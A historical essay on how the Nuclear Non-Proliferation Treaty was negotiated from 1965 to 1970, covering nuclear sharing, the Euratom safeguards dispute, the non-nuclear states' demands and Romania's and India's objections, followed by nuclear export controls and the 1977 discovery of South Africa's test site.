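Under Article I, nuclear states may not transfer nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. They also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear states may not receive such weapons or devices, or control over them, from any source, may not "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and may not seek or accept help in making them. India and Brazil wanted to keep the option of building nuclear explosives for mining or digging canals. The mention of other explosive devices ruled this out, because nobody in Geneva could name a technical difference between such a device and a bomb.

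The table compares the agreed text with the drafts of 1965.

| Arrangement | US draft, August 1965 | Soviet draft, September 1965 | Text of December 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO fleet with joint ownership and a US veto | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| US bombs on allied soil in American custody | Allowed | Allowed only if the host had no control over their placement or use | Left alone |
| Allied crews trained to deliver US warheads in war | Allowed | Forbidden | Left alone |
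| Allied ministers discussing nuclear plans | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Left alone |
| A federal Europe inheriting British or French weapons | Allowed | Not mentioned | Allowed in the US view, which Moscow did not accept |

Most of the arrangements that the treaty text leaves in place depend on the meaning of "control". The American negotiators defined it as the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear power. The Soviet side did not oppose this, though it said that control also included possession. Under either definition, an American bomb in a German bunker with American guards remains under American control. That would change only if a president released the bomb to a German aircraft in wartime, and by then, under the understanding Gromyko had accepted, the treaty would no longer apply. The argument is legally consistent but rather uncomfortable,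 because allied pilots have to train in peacetime for something the treaty forbids in peacetime. Selezneva notes that critics could call this a breach of the treaty's spirit.

The articles have other gaps. The Soviet draft of 1965 would have banned preparations for making nuclear weapons as well as making them. Sweden, which had done its own weapons research, disliked this. Its delegate, Alva Myrdal, pointed out that a state could go a long way, perhaps as far as building an enrichment plant, before it made the political decision to build a bomb. The final text bans manufacture but does not say where manufacture begins. Article II also does not stop one non-nuclear state from helping another make nuclear weapons. Timerbaev blames this on a lack of foresight, though Norway had already supplied Israel with heavy water for its reactor. Governments later came to treat such help as implicitly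 banned.

### The American interpretations

Washington could win its allies' support for the text only by telling them what it did not cover. It set out its interpretation in a list of questions and answers, which it decided to show Moscow as well. The substance had come up repeatedly since Rusk's first meetings with Gromyko, and the Soviet delegation received the document itself on 28 April 1967.

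According to the document, the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited. It covered bombs and warheads, so the United States could still sell allies the aircraft and missiles to carry them. It did not restrict consultation, planning, or the stationing of American weapons on allied territory, as long as the United States did not transfer the weapons or control over them. A new federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France, but the United States could not give weapons or control over them to any multilateral body. The Americans did not ask for Soviet approval, but they explained that the Senate would hear this interpretation before it voted, and that the United States would be unable to ratify the treaty if Moscow objected to the interpretation.

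Roshchin answered on 27 May that the Soviet Union would not be bound by a one-sided interpretation and that Washington alone was responsible for what it told its allies. He singled out the idea of a European federation. Foster replied on 2 June that nobody was asking Roshchin to agree. Rusk repeated the interpretations to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1968, and the Soviet Union did not protest.

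The Soviet Union chose to stay silent, though the result can be called an agreement to disagree, as the historian David Gill does. Timerbaev gives the reasons. Soviet officials thought that a European federation with its own bomb was unrealistic, given how firmly France in particular held on to its arsenal. The American weapons in Europe had been there for years, and the Soviet Union kept, or wanted to be able to keep, nuclear weapons on its allies' territory. It had also achieved its main aims, which were to stop the fleet and to keep West Germany from gaining control over the use of nuclear weapons.

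### Who gave way

Accounts differ on who moved first, and the split does not neatly follow nationality. McDonnell, an American working mostly from American documents, dates the first softening to Dobrynin's hint of October 1965 and treats Soviet acceptance of existing nuclear sharing as the breakthrough. Timerbaev starts with the American shift of summer 1966 and thinks the United States moved further, since it had to overcome its own resistance and that of its German ally. Selezneva, also writing from Russia, writes that Foster warned that Washington would not sign a treaty banning nuclear sharing, and that Gromyko then gave in and proposed "any recipient whatsoever" himself. Timerbaev is the better witness on who wrote the phrase, because he was in the working group. By his account, Gromyko called it American wording when he advised Moscow on 12 October to accept it. Moscow agreed on 10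 November.

The Soviet Union gave up its explicit ban on transfers to alliances and its attempt to end allied participation in the use of American weapons. It also had to tolerate McNamara's committee, which Gromyko had called unacceptable less than a year before. The United States gave up the MLF and any later version of it in which an alliance would own or control the warheads. The fleet had little support left by then, so the United States lost almost nothing militarily, and McDonnell's view that the bargain simply ratified the status quo is mostly right. For Johnson, the difficulty was telling an ally that he was withdrawing a promise his predecessors had held out for six years, and that he had settled the matter with the country the fleet was meant to deter. On the Soviet side, Timerbaev recalls little friction with allies apart from the Romanians, who were passing accounts of the bloc's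 meetings to Western delegations.

West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its own soil. It could still share in another country's weapons, and as late as July 1966 its officials said they still wanted a joint force in some form. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard came to Washington at the end of September, while Foster's group was drafting. He did not press for a fleet, but he said that Germans wanted a voice in the deterrent that protected them and assurance that it would work. A month later his ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, went to the State Department to ask about conflicting reports. He said his government had no plan to make or buy nuclear weapons, but could not consider joining a treaty until NATO had settled its own nuclear question. In effect, he was asking for West Germany's compensation to come before the treaty. Nicholas Katzenbach, the acting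 secretary, promised that there would be no agreement without consulting the allies, although the main lines of one already existed.

To make the treaty easier for West Germans to accept, Fisher had suggested in August that it last five or ten years, with a conference before it expired, so that they would not feel they were renouncing the bomb forever. A change of government in Bonn helped more. Erhard's government fell that autumn, and in December Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat who wanted better relations with Moscow, became foreign minister. He thought it unwise to hold up a treaty for an allied force that might never exist. On 8 December he told the American ambassador that Germany did not want to possess nuclear weapons, and that he hoped the treaty would take account of the legitimate interests of states without them.

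## From a two-power draft to a treaty, 1967–1970

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on which transfers of nuclear weapons to ban. They now had to persuade other governments to accept a rule that exempted them. Their draft defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covered the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country that signed would renounce nuclear weapons and, if negotiators could settle the details, admit inspectors.

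In February 1967 the talks moved to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The American and Soviet co-chairs did the drafting, but the committee worked by consensus, so its eight non-aligned members had some power to hold up the text. On 24 August the co-chairs presented their draft as two separate papers with identical wording. Timerbaev explains that Moscow was not politically ready to call the treaty Soviet-American while parts of it were still unsettled. The committee's record shows that the Indian delegate, V. C. Trivedi, had to cite two document numbers for the one text when he replied. In both papers Article III was only a heading about international control, because the two governments could not agree on who should inspect Western Europe's nuclear plants.

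### Who would inspect Western Europe

Neither government at first demanded compulsory inspection. The Soviet draft of 1965 did not mention safeguards. The American draft asked states only to cooperate in applying the safeguards of the IAEA or an equivalent body, because allies such as Britain and Italy wanted nothing stronger. The US Atomic Energy Commission and its supporters in Congress wanted stronger safeguards, and Soviet officials came to support the idea because it would put inspectors into West German plants. In December 1966 Seaborg, the commission's chairman, told Rusk that Moscow would probably accept compulsory safeguards if no inspectors came to the Soviet Union and the treaty did not treat Euratom as the IAEA's equal.

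Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had its own inspectors, who checked civilian plants in its six member states: France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The members liked this partly because they feared industrial espionage. Francis Perrin, the head of France's atomic energy commission, had told Seaborg in 1964 that IAEA inspectors could come from any country, even Russia. Soviet officials saw Euratom inspection as West Germany and its allies inspecting themselves. Some Americans privately agreed. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, warned that other regions would want the same privilege, leading to a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom".

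In March 1967 Foster proposed a transition period of up to three years, during which the IAEA would only verify that Euratom's system worked. If the two organisations had not agreed on a method by then, the IAEA's own safeguards would apply. The West German coalition rejected this, although Brandt thought it acceptable.

Four junior negotiators, Bunn and Culver Gleysteen for the United States and Timerbaev and Vladimir Shustov for the Soviet Union, found a solution. They had been discussing the problem on boat trips and on an excursion up a mountain above Montreux. Timerbaev suggested letting non-nuclear states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA either individually or together with other states. The IAEA's statute already allowed agreements with groups, and the Latin American countries had just used similar wording in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made their region a nuclear-weapon-free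 zone. Under this formula, Euratom's non-nuclear members could negotiate as a group and keep their inspectors. The IAEA would still have to verify that nobody was diverting material, by checking Euratom's reports and making its own inspections.

The two delegations then presented the text to their own governments as the other side's proposal, presumably so that it would look like a concession. They sent it to Washington as the "Roshchin plan" and to Moscow as the "Foster plan". This nearly went wrong when Gromyko mentioned the Foster plan to the American ambassador, who knew it as the Roshchin plan. The ambassador's telegram baffled the State Department.

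Washington's allies wanted further changes, and on 2 November the Americans offered a version that put more weight on negotiating with the IAEA and applied safeguards to nuclear material without singling out reactors. According to a document in the National Security Archive's collection, the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov complained that Moscow saw it as an ultimatum. He said the question now had to go to the Politburo, where it was "exceedingly difficult" to settle a technical matter. The Soviet government accepted the text in January 1968. It gave up its demand that the IAEA inspect Euratom countries directly, on the same terms as everywhere else, and Euratom gave up its claim to be the only inspector. Safeguards agreements would have to take effect within eighteen months of the start of negotiations, but according to Timerbaev, the IAEA began applying safeguards in the Euratom countries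 only in 1978.

Article III applies safeguards to nuclear material in all the peaceful activities of a non-nuclear state. Its second paragraph forbids every party to export such material, or equipment designed to make it, to any non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply to the material. A deliberate gap allowed a non-nuclear state to withdraw material from inspection to use as naval fuel. The Americans explained, and the Soviets agreed, that this was allowed because a submarine reactor is not a weapon.

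West Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium also complained that inspection would burden their nuclear industries and spare their American and British competitors. In response, President Johnson offered on 2 December 1967 to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance, once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain made a similar offer three days later. The Soviet Union made no such offer, and Gromyko had told Rusk in June that the idea was irrelevant to the treaty. Moscow accepted IAEA safeguards on a few of its own plants only in 1985.

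### What the non-nuclear states obtained

The 1965 drafts had no articles on peaceful technology or disarmament. Both subjects entered the treaty because states without nuclear weapons asked for something in return for renouncing them, and Mexico was the most effective of these states.

The August 1967 draft already recognised a right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, wanted a legal duty on the advanced countries to help the others, since a country that gave up weapons research would also give up its scientific benefits. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, went further and proposed that the nuclear powers regularly hand over some of their fissile material. In the final Article IV, parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so are to cooperate in developing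 nuclear energy, especially in non-nuclear states. Seaborg thought the non-nuclear countries' demands in return for signing were getting out of control.

Article V promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost. Mexico drafted it as a substitute for letting them build their own nuclear explosives. Both superpowers had programmes for using such explosions in civil engineering, and the Soviet Union eventually carried out 124 of them. No country formally asked for the service, because of the fallout and because almost nobody found a use for it.

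Article VI concerns disarmament. In March 1966 Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, asked for a legal obligation to halt the arms race and to reduce and eliminate nuclear stockpiles. Mexico supplied a draft in September 1967 that listed the things to negotiate, including a ban on all use of nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. The co-chairs adopted its framework in their draft of 18 January 1968 but removed the list. Sweden then obtained two additions, which appeared in the draft of 11 March. "Disarmament" became "nuclear disarmament", and the arms race was to end "at an early date". Romania's proposal of a five-year deadline was not adopted.

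In its final form, Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith but not to reach an agreement. When Mexico tried again in May 1968 to add a halt to the manufacture and improvement of nuclear weapons, American officials replied that this would mean "standing guard over every weapon". Late that month Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, asked the Americans whether they would accept stronger wording. They refused, and he dropped the matter. His government may have meant the offer seriously, but it also risked nothing by making it, because Washington was certain to refuse.

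The two powers wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but Italy and West Germany did not, and American officials suspected that both wanted to be able to leave eventually. Brandt proposed five-year terms, and Italy wanted a fixed number of years after which any party could leave on six months' notice. Under the compromise in Article X, the treaty would run for twenty-five years, and a conference would then decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The parties could not let the treaty lapse at that point, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

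The treaty provided for a review conference after five years. In December 1967 Moscow had instructed its delegation to oppose regular conferences because they might destabilise the treaty, but Sweden secured a clause that allowed a majority of parties to call one every five years. Britain added a provision that the conferences should also consider the aims in the preamble, which mentioned an end to nuclear tests. The conferences were the non-nuclear states' main means of holding the nuclear powers to Article VI.

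Article X also allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Two days before the UN vote, Rusk received a study in which the political scientist Richard Rosecrance pointed out how a country could use this together with Article IV. It could legally stockpile fissile material under safeguards and practise implosion with ordinary explosives until it reached "nuclear pregnancy", then leave the treaty and assemble a bomb. Rosecrance thought that Washington had little power to stop this, and that American forces and commitments abroad would do most to keep such countries from wanting a bomb.

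### Promises of protection

A state that renounced nuclear weapons might reasonably ask who would defend it against a state that had them. It might want the nuclear powers to promise to help if someone attacked it with nuclear weapons, and never to use such weapons against it themselves.

The two governments could not agree on the second promise. In 1966 Kosygin had offered not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties that had none on their territory. This left out West Germany and every other ally that hosted American bombs, and Washington would not accept a formula that discriminated among its allies. The American version would have protected any non-nuclear party that was not taking part in an attack supported by a nuclear state. Vorontsov objected that this would stop the Soviet Union from using nuclear weapons against West Germany, where American ones were based. The US Joint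 Chiefs of Staff disliked the idea of any such promise and feared it would set a precedent for further limits on American nuclear options.

The non-nuclear states therefore got only a promise of help. On 19 June 1968 the Security Council passed a resolution under which its nuclear-armed permanent members would have to act immediately against nuclear aggression or the threat of it, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made matching declarations. The promise was weak because each of the three could veto council action. It was weaker still for India, which feared China. The People's Republic had no seat on the council in 1968, but it took over China's seat and veto in 1971. Hunt's history *The Nuclear Club* quotes an Indian journalist who saw the treaty as dividing the world into the nuclear powers, the allies they protected and everyone else.

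### Romania and its protector

The Soviet Union also had to defend the treaty within its alliance. On 17 and 18 March 1967, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, and Kosygin met in Moscow with Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's party leader, and his prime minister, Ion Gheorghe Maurer. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has the Soviet minutes for both days, the first titled *Record of Conversations between L. I. Brezhnev and N. Ceausescu, 17 March* (1967). Neither Brezhnev nor Kosygin checked the minutes. The quotations below come from the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*, a commentary on these minutes and those of a second meeting in Sofia a year later.

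Ceaușescu wanted the treaty to include steps toward disarmament and promises that nuclear states would not attack non-nuclear states or let anyone blackmail them. The draft still had no provisions on safeguards, which he called a "blank check" for American interference in other countries' peaceful nuclear programmes. Without disarmament or guarantees, he said, the treaty would "put a wolf in charge of guarding the sheep". He meant the United States, which was then fighting in Vietnam, but Brezhnev noticed that the criticism applied equally to the Soviet Union.

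Brezhnev replied that the countries likely to build nuclear weapons were mostly American allies or friends. He named Sweden, Israel, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Brazil, and Kosygin added that India could build them if it was willing to let its people go hungry. They thought the treaty would restrict the West without hurting the socialist countries, and Brezhnev hoped it would help break up NATO. He said Romania needed no guarantees because it already had the "reliable shield" of Soviet nuclear weapons. Gromyko argued that the treaty did no direct harm to socialist countries, but Ceaușescu disagreed.

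Kosygin's best argument was about what was negotiable. He asked why a treaty that had to wait for limits on American weapons should not also wait for general disarmament and the closing of all foreign bases. Gromyko added that guarantees raised a legal difficulty, because no international body had defined aggression and a nuclear state could blackmail its neighbour without firing a shot. These were fair points, but they did not answer Maurer's complaint that socialist countries that signed would be legally accepting a position inferior to that of the United States. When Brezhnev and Kosygin warned that nuclear weapons would spread without a treaty, Maurer said, "At least our hands will not be tied." Brezhnev asked whether this meant that Romania intended to build them. Maurer had already said that it did not, mainly because it could not, and that it might see things differently if it could.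 One historian reads this as a wish to keep the option open. Maurer may also have been irritated that the Soviet Union, his small country's protector, had just told it that it had no prospects.

By March 1968 the draft included the new articles, and Ceaușescu admitted that they improved it. At the Warsaw Pact meeting in Sofia, Brezhnev asked whether the allies would present a united front or "waste our time arguing over each point", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation* (1968). Ceaușescu still wanted more, including review conferences every five years, which the draft of 11 March partly provided. Kosygin defended the Johnson administration's negotiating position to his communist ally, warning that extremists in the United States were pressing the government, that the treaty could easily fail there, and that pushing for more could wreck it. On the second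 day Ceaușescu proposed that nobody sign until American aggression in Vietnam ended. Brezhnev refused, and the other six members endorsed the draft without Romania.

A month later, Brezhnev presented the treaty to his Central Committee as a way to bar West Germany from nuclear weapons (*Excerpts from Leonid Ilyich Brezhnev's speech at the April 1968 Plenum*, 1968). Romania still signed on the first day. It had won a clause under which amendments would bind only the states that ratified them, and its leaders knew they had few alternatives.

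### Reluctant allies and an Indian refusal

Washington had consulted its allies more than Moscow had, and it had to make more concessions to them. Kurt Kiesinger, the West German chancellor, told his advisers in January 1968 that Bonn should not obstruct the treaty, but Strauss, now finance minister, opposed it and could bring down the coalition. Some West Germans feared that NATO might end before the treaty did, leaving them without a security guarantee or nuclear weapons of their own. Johnson therefore reaffirmed America's alliance commitments in his speech at the signing ceremony. When the West German defence minister told him later that month that his government still had problems to resolve, Johnson joked that he had thought the Germans had practically written the treaty.

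Other US allies had doubts. Italian diplomats complained of permanent second-class status. John Gorton, the Australian prime minister, did not want to give up the nuclear option for twenty-five years, and his atomic energy officials told American visitors that Australia could make a weapon at very short notice. France said it would not sign but would behave exactly as if it had.

India refused outright to sign. In late 1967 the Canadian high commissioner, James George, warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that Canada's parliament would probably review the country's aid and nuclear cooperation if India did not sign. She answered that he did not understand her dilemma, and that with China behind her and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines" she had to keep the option of making nuclear weapons. China had tested its first bomb only two years after defeating India in a border war, and the treaty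 would recognise China as a nuclear power even if China did not sign.

Indian officials also objected on principle. Trivedi said in 1967 that India could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons but not in the peaceful development of the atom. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, told an American official in April 1968 that he could support the treaty if the superpowers froze their arsenals, guarantees against nuclear threats were stronger, and either all countries or none could make peaceful nuclear explosives. Sarabhai opposed an Indian explosives programme, so his arguments were not simply a cover for wanting a bomb, though they suited Gandhi, who wanted to keep the option open.

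### From the General Assembly to Prague

Soviet officials wanted the UN General Assembly to take up the treaty quickly, before a conference of non-nuclear states due in the summer of 1968 could complicate matters. The Americans feared losing the vote but agreed to reconvene the assembly on 24 April. Both governments lobbied for the same text. Moscow had its ambassadors explain its position to their host governments, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memo to Soviet Ambassadors to Notify Heads of State* (1968). Washington planned to isolate states that were close to building a bomb, such as India, from the large majority that had no prospect of building one. Both delegations agreed to a few last changes to the articles on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, mostly to satisfy Mexico.

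On 12 June the assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and India, France, Brazil, Argentina, Algeria and Spain were among those that abstained. By Hunt's count, 55 countries signed the treaty on 1 July in Washington, London and Moscow, but West Germany, Italy and Japan did not. The same day Johnson announced that he and Kosygin would soon begin talks on limiting strategic missiles and missile defences, which gave Article VI some early credibility.

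Seven weeks later Soviet and other Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty on 17 September. But Nixon, the Republican candidate in the November election, said he supported the treaty and opposed ratifying it so soon after the invasion, and the full Senate put off its vote. The invasion also gave West German and Italian opponents a new reason for delay, and the missile talks did not begin until late 1969.

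Nixon was unenthusiastic about the treaty once in office. Morton Halperin, who worked for Kissinger, later said that neither man believed in it and that Kissinger thought the spread of nuclear weapons would be a good thing. A memorandum from Kissinger ruled out pressing other countries to sign, especially West Germany. But Nixon resubmitted the treaty to the Senate in February 1969, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 15 on 13 March. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had shown again how Moscow treated its neighbours, but it had not given the United States any new reason to want more nuclear states.

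Moscow waited for Washington to act before ratifying the treaty. In November 1969 Gromyko told the Soviet leadership that the treaty's opponents in Bonn were using the superpowers' failure to ratify as an excuse, and that it was time to remove it. The two governments completed ratification together on 24 November, and West Germany, where Brandt was now chancellor, signed that month. The treaty needed ratification by its three depositary governments, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and by forty other states. It entered into force on 5 March 1970.

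### An unequal bargain?

The treaty's terms are unequal. Non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while the five nuclear states kept their arsenals and accepted only a duty to negotiate, with no deadline or inspections. Zhou Enlai called the treaty a plot to turn other countries into protectorates. Timerbaev, who helped write it and was proud of it, concedes that the two superpowers set its main terms and were not ready to give up their privileges.

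The best defence of the treaty is that a non-nuclear state also gained restraint from its neighbours. As Hunt points out, most of the 124 countries in the assembly had little chance of producing fissile material in quantity, so they gave up something they could not have had. In exchange, the treaty might spare them a regional arms race they were bound to lose. Iran's ambassador urged the smaller powers to take the lead in supporting the treaty, and thought this would not be "a bad role in which to be cast".

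If this defence is right, states should have been most likely to refuse when a rival would remain unbound, and several of the refusals fit. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. American and Soviet officials expected Argentina and Chile to wait for Brazil. The treaty would have required India to forgo nuclear weapons while allowing China, the neighbour that worried it most, to keep them. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, wrote that the treaty could not assure his country that its neighbours would never obtain nuclear weapons, although his ambassador in Washington had said that Israel wanted to keep the Arabs guessing. Brazil fits less well, since it had no nuclear neighbour and its objections concerned sovereignty and a twenty-five-year technological freeze.

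Mutual restraint was also not enough for the industrial countries that could have built a bomb. For West Germany, Japan and Italy, the American alliance mattered at least as much. Hunt argued in a talk, summarised in the Wilson Center's *The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966-1968*, that Moscow's cooperation was necessary but mostly played a supporting role, and that the treaty also rested on American alliances and the UN. This seems right about how the countries were won over, but it understates the Soviet role in the drafting. Without Soviet pressure, Euratom would probably have gone on inspecting itself.

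So the bargain was unequal, but most of the states that accepted it were still better off with it. The two superpowers had already described the treaty differently on the first day of debate in the General Assembly committee. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador, listed stopping the spread of weapons, sharing peaceful technology and encouraging disarmament as three purposes of the treaty. Kuznetsov said its main purpose was to close every path to possessing nuclear weapons. The drafting history supports Kuznetsov, since neither government's 1965 draft included articles on technology or disarmament. But those articles helped win the votes, and the states that had asked for them expected results. The review conferences of 1980 and 1990 both ended without an agreed final document, largely because of disputes over Article VI.

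## Export rules, shared warnings and tolerated exceptions, 1971–1990

The United States and the Soviet Union kept enormous nuclear arsenals while asking other countries to do without nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Notebook, a series of estimates by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, puts the American stockpile at about 29,600 warheads in 1968 and the Soviet one at about 9,500. In 1986, when the combined total peaked, the United States had about 23,300 and the Soviet Union about 40,000. The American figures come from declassified government data, while the Soviet ones are outside estimates. An older estimate put the Soviet stockpile in 1986 at 45,000. The missile agreements of the 1970s limited launchers, and both sides responded by fitting more warheads to each missile.

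Non-nuclear governments could reasonably say that the superpowers were ignoring Article VI. But the superpowers worked quite hard to apply the rest of the treaty, mainly by controlling exports and pressuring particular countries.

### The trigger list

The export rule in Article III covered equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using nuclear material, but it didn't say which equipment counted. An exporter that applied the rule strictly would lose sales to one that applied it loosely. In 1971 a group of supplier governments began meeting in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, to agree on a common interpretation.

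The Zangger Committee drew up a trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. The list included reactors and their main components, heavy water, very pure graphite, and equipment for making fuel, reprocessing spent fuel and enriching uranium. A buyer that had no nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty had to promise not to use the item for a nuclear explosive and to accept IAEA safeguards on the material involved. It could resell the item only on the same terms. In August 1974 the United States, the Soviet Union and several other governments notified the IAEA that they would follow the list.

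The committee's rules had two large gaps. France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty and did not take part in the committee. The safeguards also applied only to a country's imports and what it made with them, so a buyer outside the treaty could run an inspected foreign reactor next to an uninspected plant of its own.

India had by then shown how weak the earlier export conditions were. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that contained American heavy water. The IAEA did not inspect the reactor. Canada had only India's promise to use the reactor peacefully, and India called the explosion peaceful.

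### The London suppliers

American officials wanted stricter rules that would also bind France. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, worried that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt" if it lectured the other suppliers. His staff advised him to bring in the Soviets first, as William Potter and Sarah Bidgood recount in *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (War on the Rocks). The staff expected the Soviets to agree to much of what Washington wanted, and the deputy secretary, Robert Ingersoll, could find no area of nuclear exports in which Soviet policy was less restrictive than American policy.

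Seven governments met in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France insisted that the meetings stay confidential. The group, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had fifteen members by 1977, after Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland joined.

The members agreed on their guidelines in September 1977 and published them early the next year. A buyer had to give a formal assurance that it would not use the imports for any nuclear explosive, which ruled out India's argument about peaceful explosions. It had to accept safeguards on trigger-list items and on plants it built by copying transferred technology. It also had to protect the items against theft and get the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive ones. The suppliers promised only to "exercise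 restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, whose products can go into a bomb.

The word "restraint" was a compromise with France and West Germany. France was selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In June 1975 West Germany had agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted tighter limits on such sales. Both also supported full-scope safeguards, which would require a buyer to open all its nuclear plants to inspection before importing anything on the list. France and West Germany refused, and the suppliers did not adopt that condition until 1992.

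The Soviet Union gave up little by being strict. It had few nuclear customers outside its own bloc, and it usually supplied the fuel for the reactors it exported and took back the spent fuel, so its customers kept no plutonium. It could also enjoy siding with Washington against Washington's allies. In 1977 the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, Valentin Falin, told the West German government to take the American objections to the Brazilian deal seriously. Falin objected to the enrichment and reprocessing technology but not to the reactors. Aleksandr Kolbin describes the episode, relying on a Brazilian diplomatic cable, in *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2021), edited by Orlov and Semenov. The Soviet press did not report Falin's visit, because Moscow did not want developing countries to think it was helping the United States keep technology from them. Moscow also hoped that helping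 on Brazil would improve the chances of an agreement on strategic missiles.

The pressure had mixed results. In June 1977 West Germany announced that it would license no more exports of reprocessing plants, but it kept its contract with Brazil. France had made a similar announcement in December 1976, and in 1978 it stopped work on Pakistan's plant. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed less than they had appeared to in London. President Jimmy Carter wanted to discourage all civilian use of plutonium, while Soviet planners wanted reactors that ran on it. The Soviets liked the idea of regional fuel centres, where several countries would share one plant, partly because their own bloc already had a similar arrangement, with the processing done in the Soviet Union.

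### Seventeen days in August 1977

South Africa had not signed the treaty and allowed no inspectors into its pilot uranium enrichment plant. It had drilled two shafts about 750 feet deep at Vastrap, a remote site in the Kalahari Desert. Potter and Bidgood think a spy in the South African navy told Moscow where to look. A Soviet satellite had identified the site about a week before Moscow raised the alarm, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

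On 6 August 1977 a Soviet diplomat delivered a message to the White House in which Leonid Brezhnev said South Africa was completing a nuclear weapon and preparing to test it. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), Brezhnev asked Carter and other governments for "energetic efforts" to prevent another state from acquiring nuclear weapons. On 8 August he wrote to James Callaghan, the British prime minister, and the Soviet news agency published the accusation.

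American officials asked Pretoria for an explanation, and on 10 August South Africa assured them that its nuclear work was entirely peaceful. That day Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev. Christopher's *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977) accepts that the two powers have a special responsibility to prevent proliferation, but states that the United States has no evidence of a planned test. It asks for the site's coordinates, size and layout so that Washington can judge for itself. It also complains about the press statement, pointing out that Washington had avoided public comment when raising sensitive questions with Moscow. The British papers, however, suggest that the United States had similar satellite pictures and did not tell Britain until after Brezhnev's letter, though possibly nobody had yet examined them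 closely.

By 13 August 1977 American intelligence had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (Farley 1977), a State Department memorandum of that day, Philip Farley judged that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility, though he could not tell whether a test was imminent. He did not expect better information soon and recommended acting on the available evidence. He also worried that a UN conference against apartheid would open in Lagos on 22 August, and that other governments might take the matter to the Security Council before American diplomacy had a chance to work.

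Farley wanted to demand an inspection of the site within days and to end all nuclear cooperation if South Africa refused. He reasoned that if South Africa agreed, it almost certainly had nothing to hide. He thought a refusal could also be acceptable if South Africa quietly dismantled the site without admitting its purpose, ruled out further testing, joined the treaty and opened all its nuclear plants to inspection. He also advised telling Israel not to associate itself with South Africa on the matter.

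On 14 August Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, asked his French counterpart, Louis de Guiringaud, to join in requesting an inspection. France was building South Africa's first nuclear power station, and its support would matter most. In the message, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), Vance compared South Africa's talk of "peaceful purposes" with India's. He added that Washington was asking Moscow to take no step in the coming week that might spoil the effort.

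Carter wrote to Brezhnev on 15 August that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report. White House officials later described the exchange to the New York Times, whose account appears in NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. They said that Britain, France and West Germany readily joined the effort, and that the Soviet Union, having no relations with South Africa, did no more than write to Washington. The officials were impressed that Brezhnev had written privately and in a reasonable tone instead of simply denouncing the West for supplying South Africa's technology, though he had also done some of that in the press statement. NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023) records that British officials noticed the accusation came just before the Lagos conference, so Moscow may well have wanted both to stop a test and to embarrass the West.

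The South Africans denied everything, including in one meeting described as stormy in the British file. William Bowdler, the American ambassador, passed on Carter's warning that a nuclear explosion would have the "most serious consequences" for relations. On 19 August Vance set out the American evidence in a letter to Pik Botha, the South African foreign minister (*Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (1977)). De Guiringaud spoke about the danger on French radio on 22 August.

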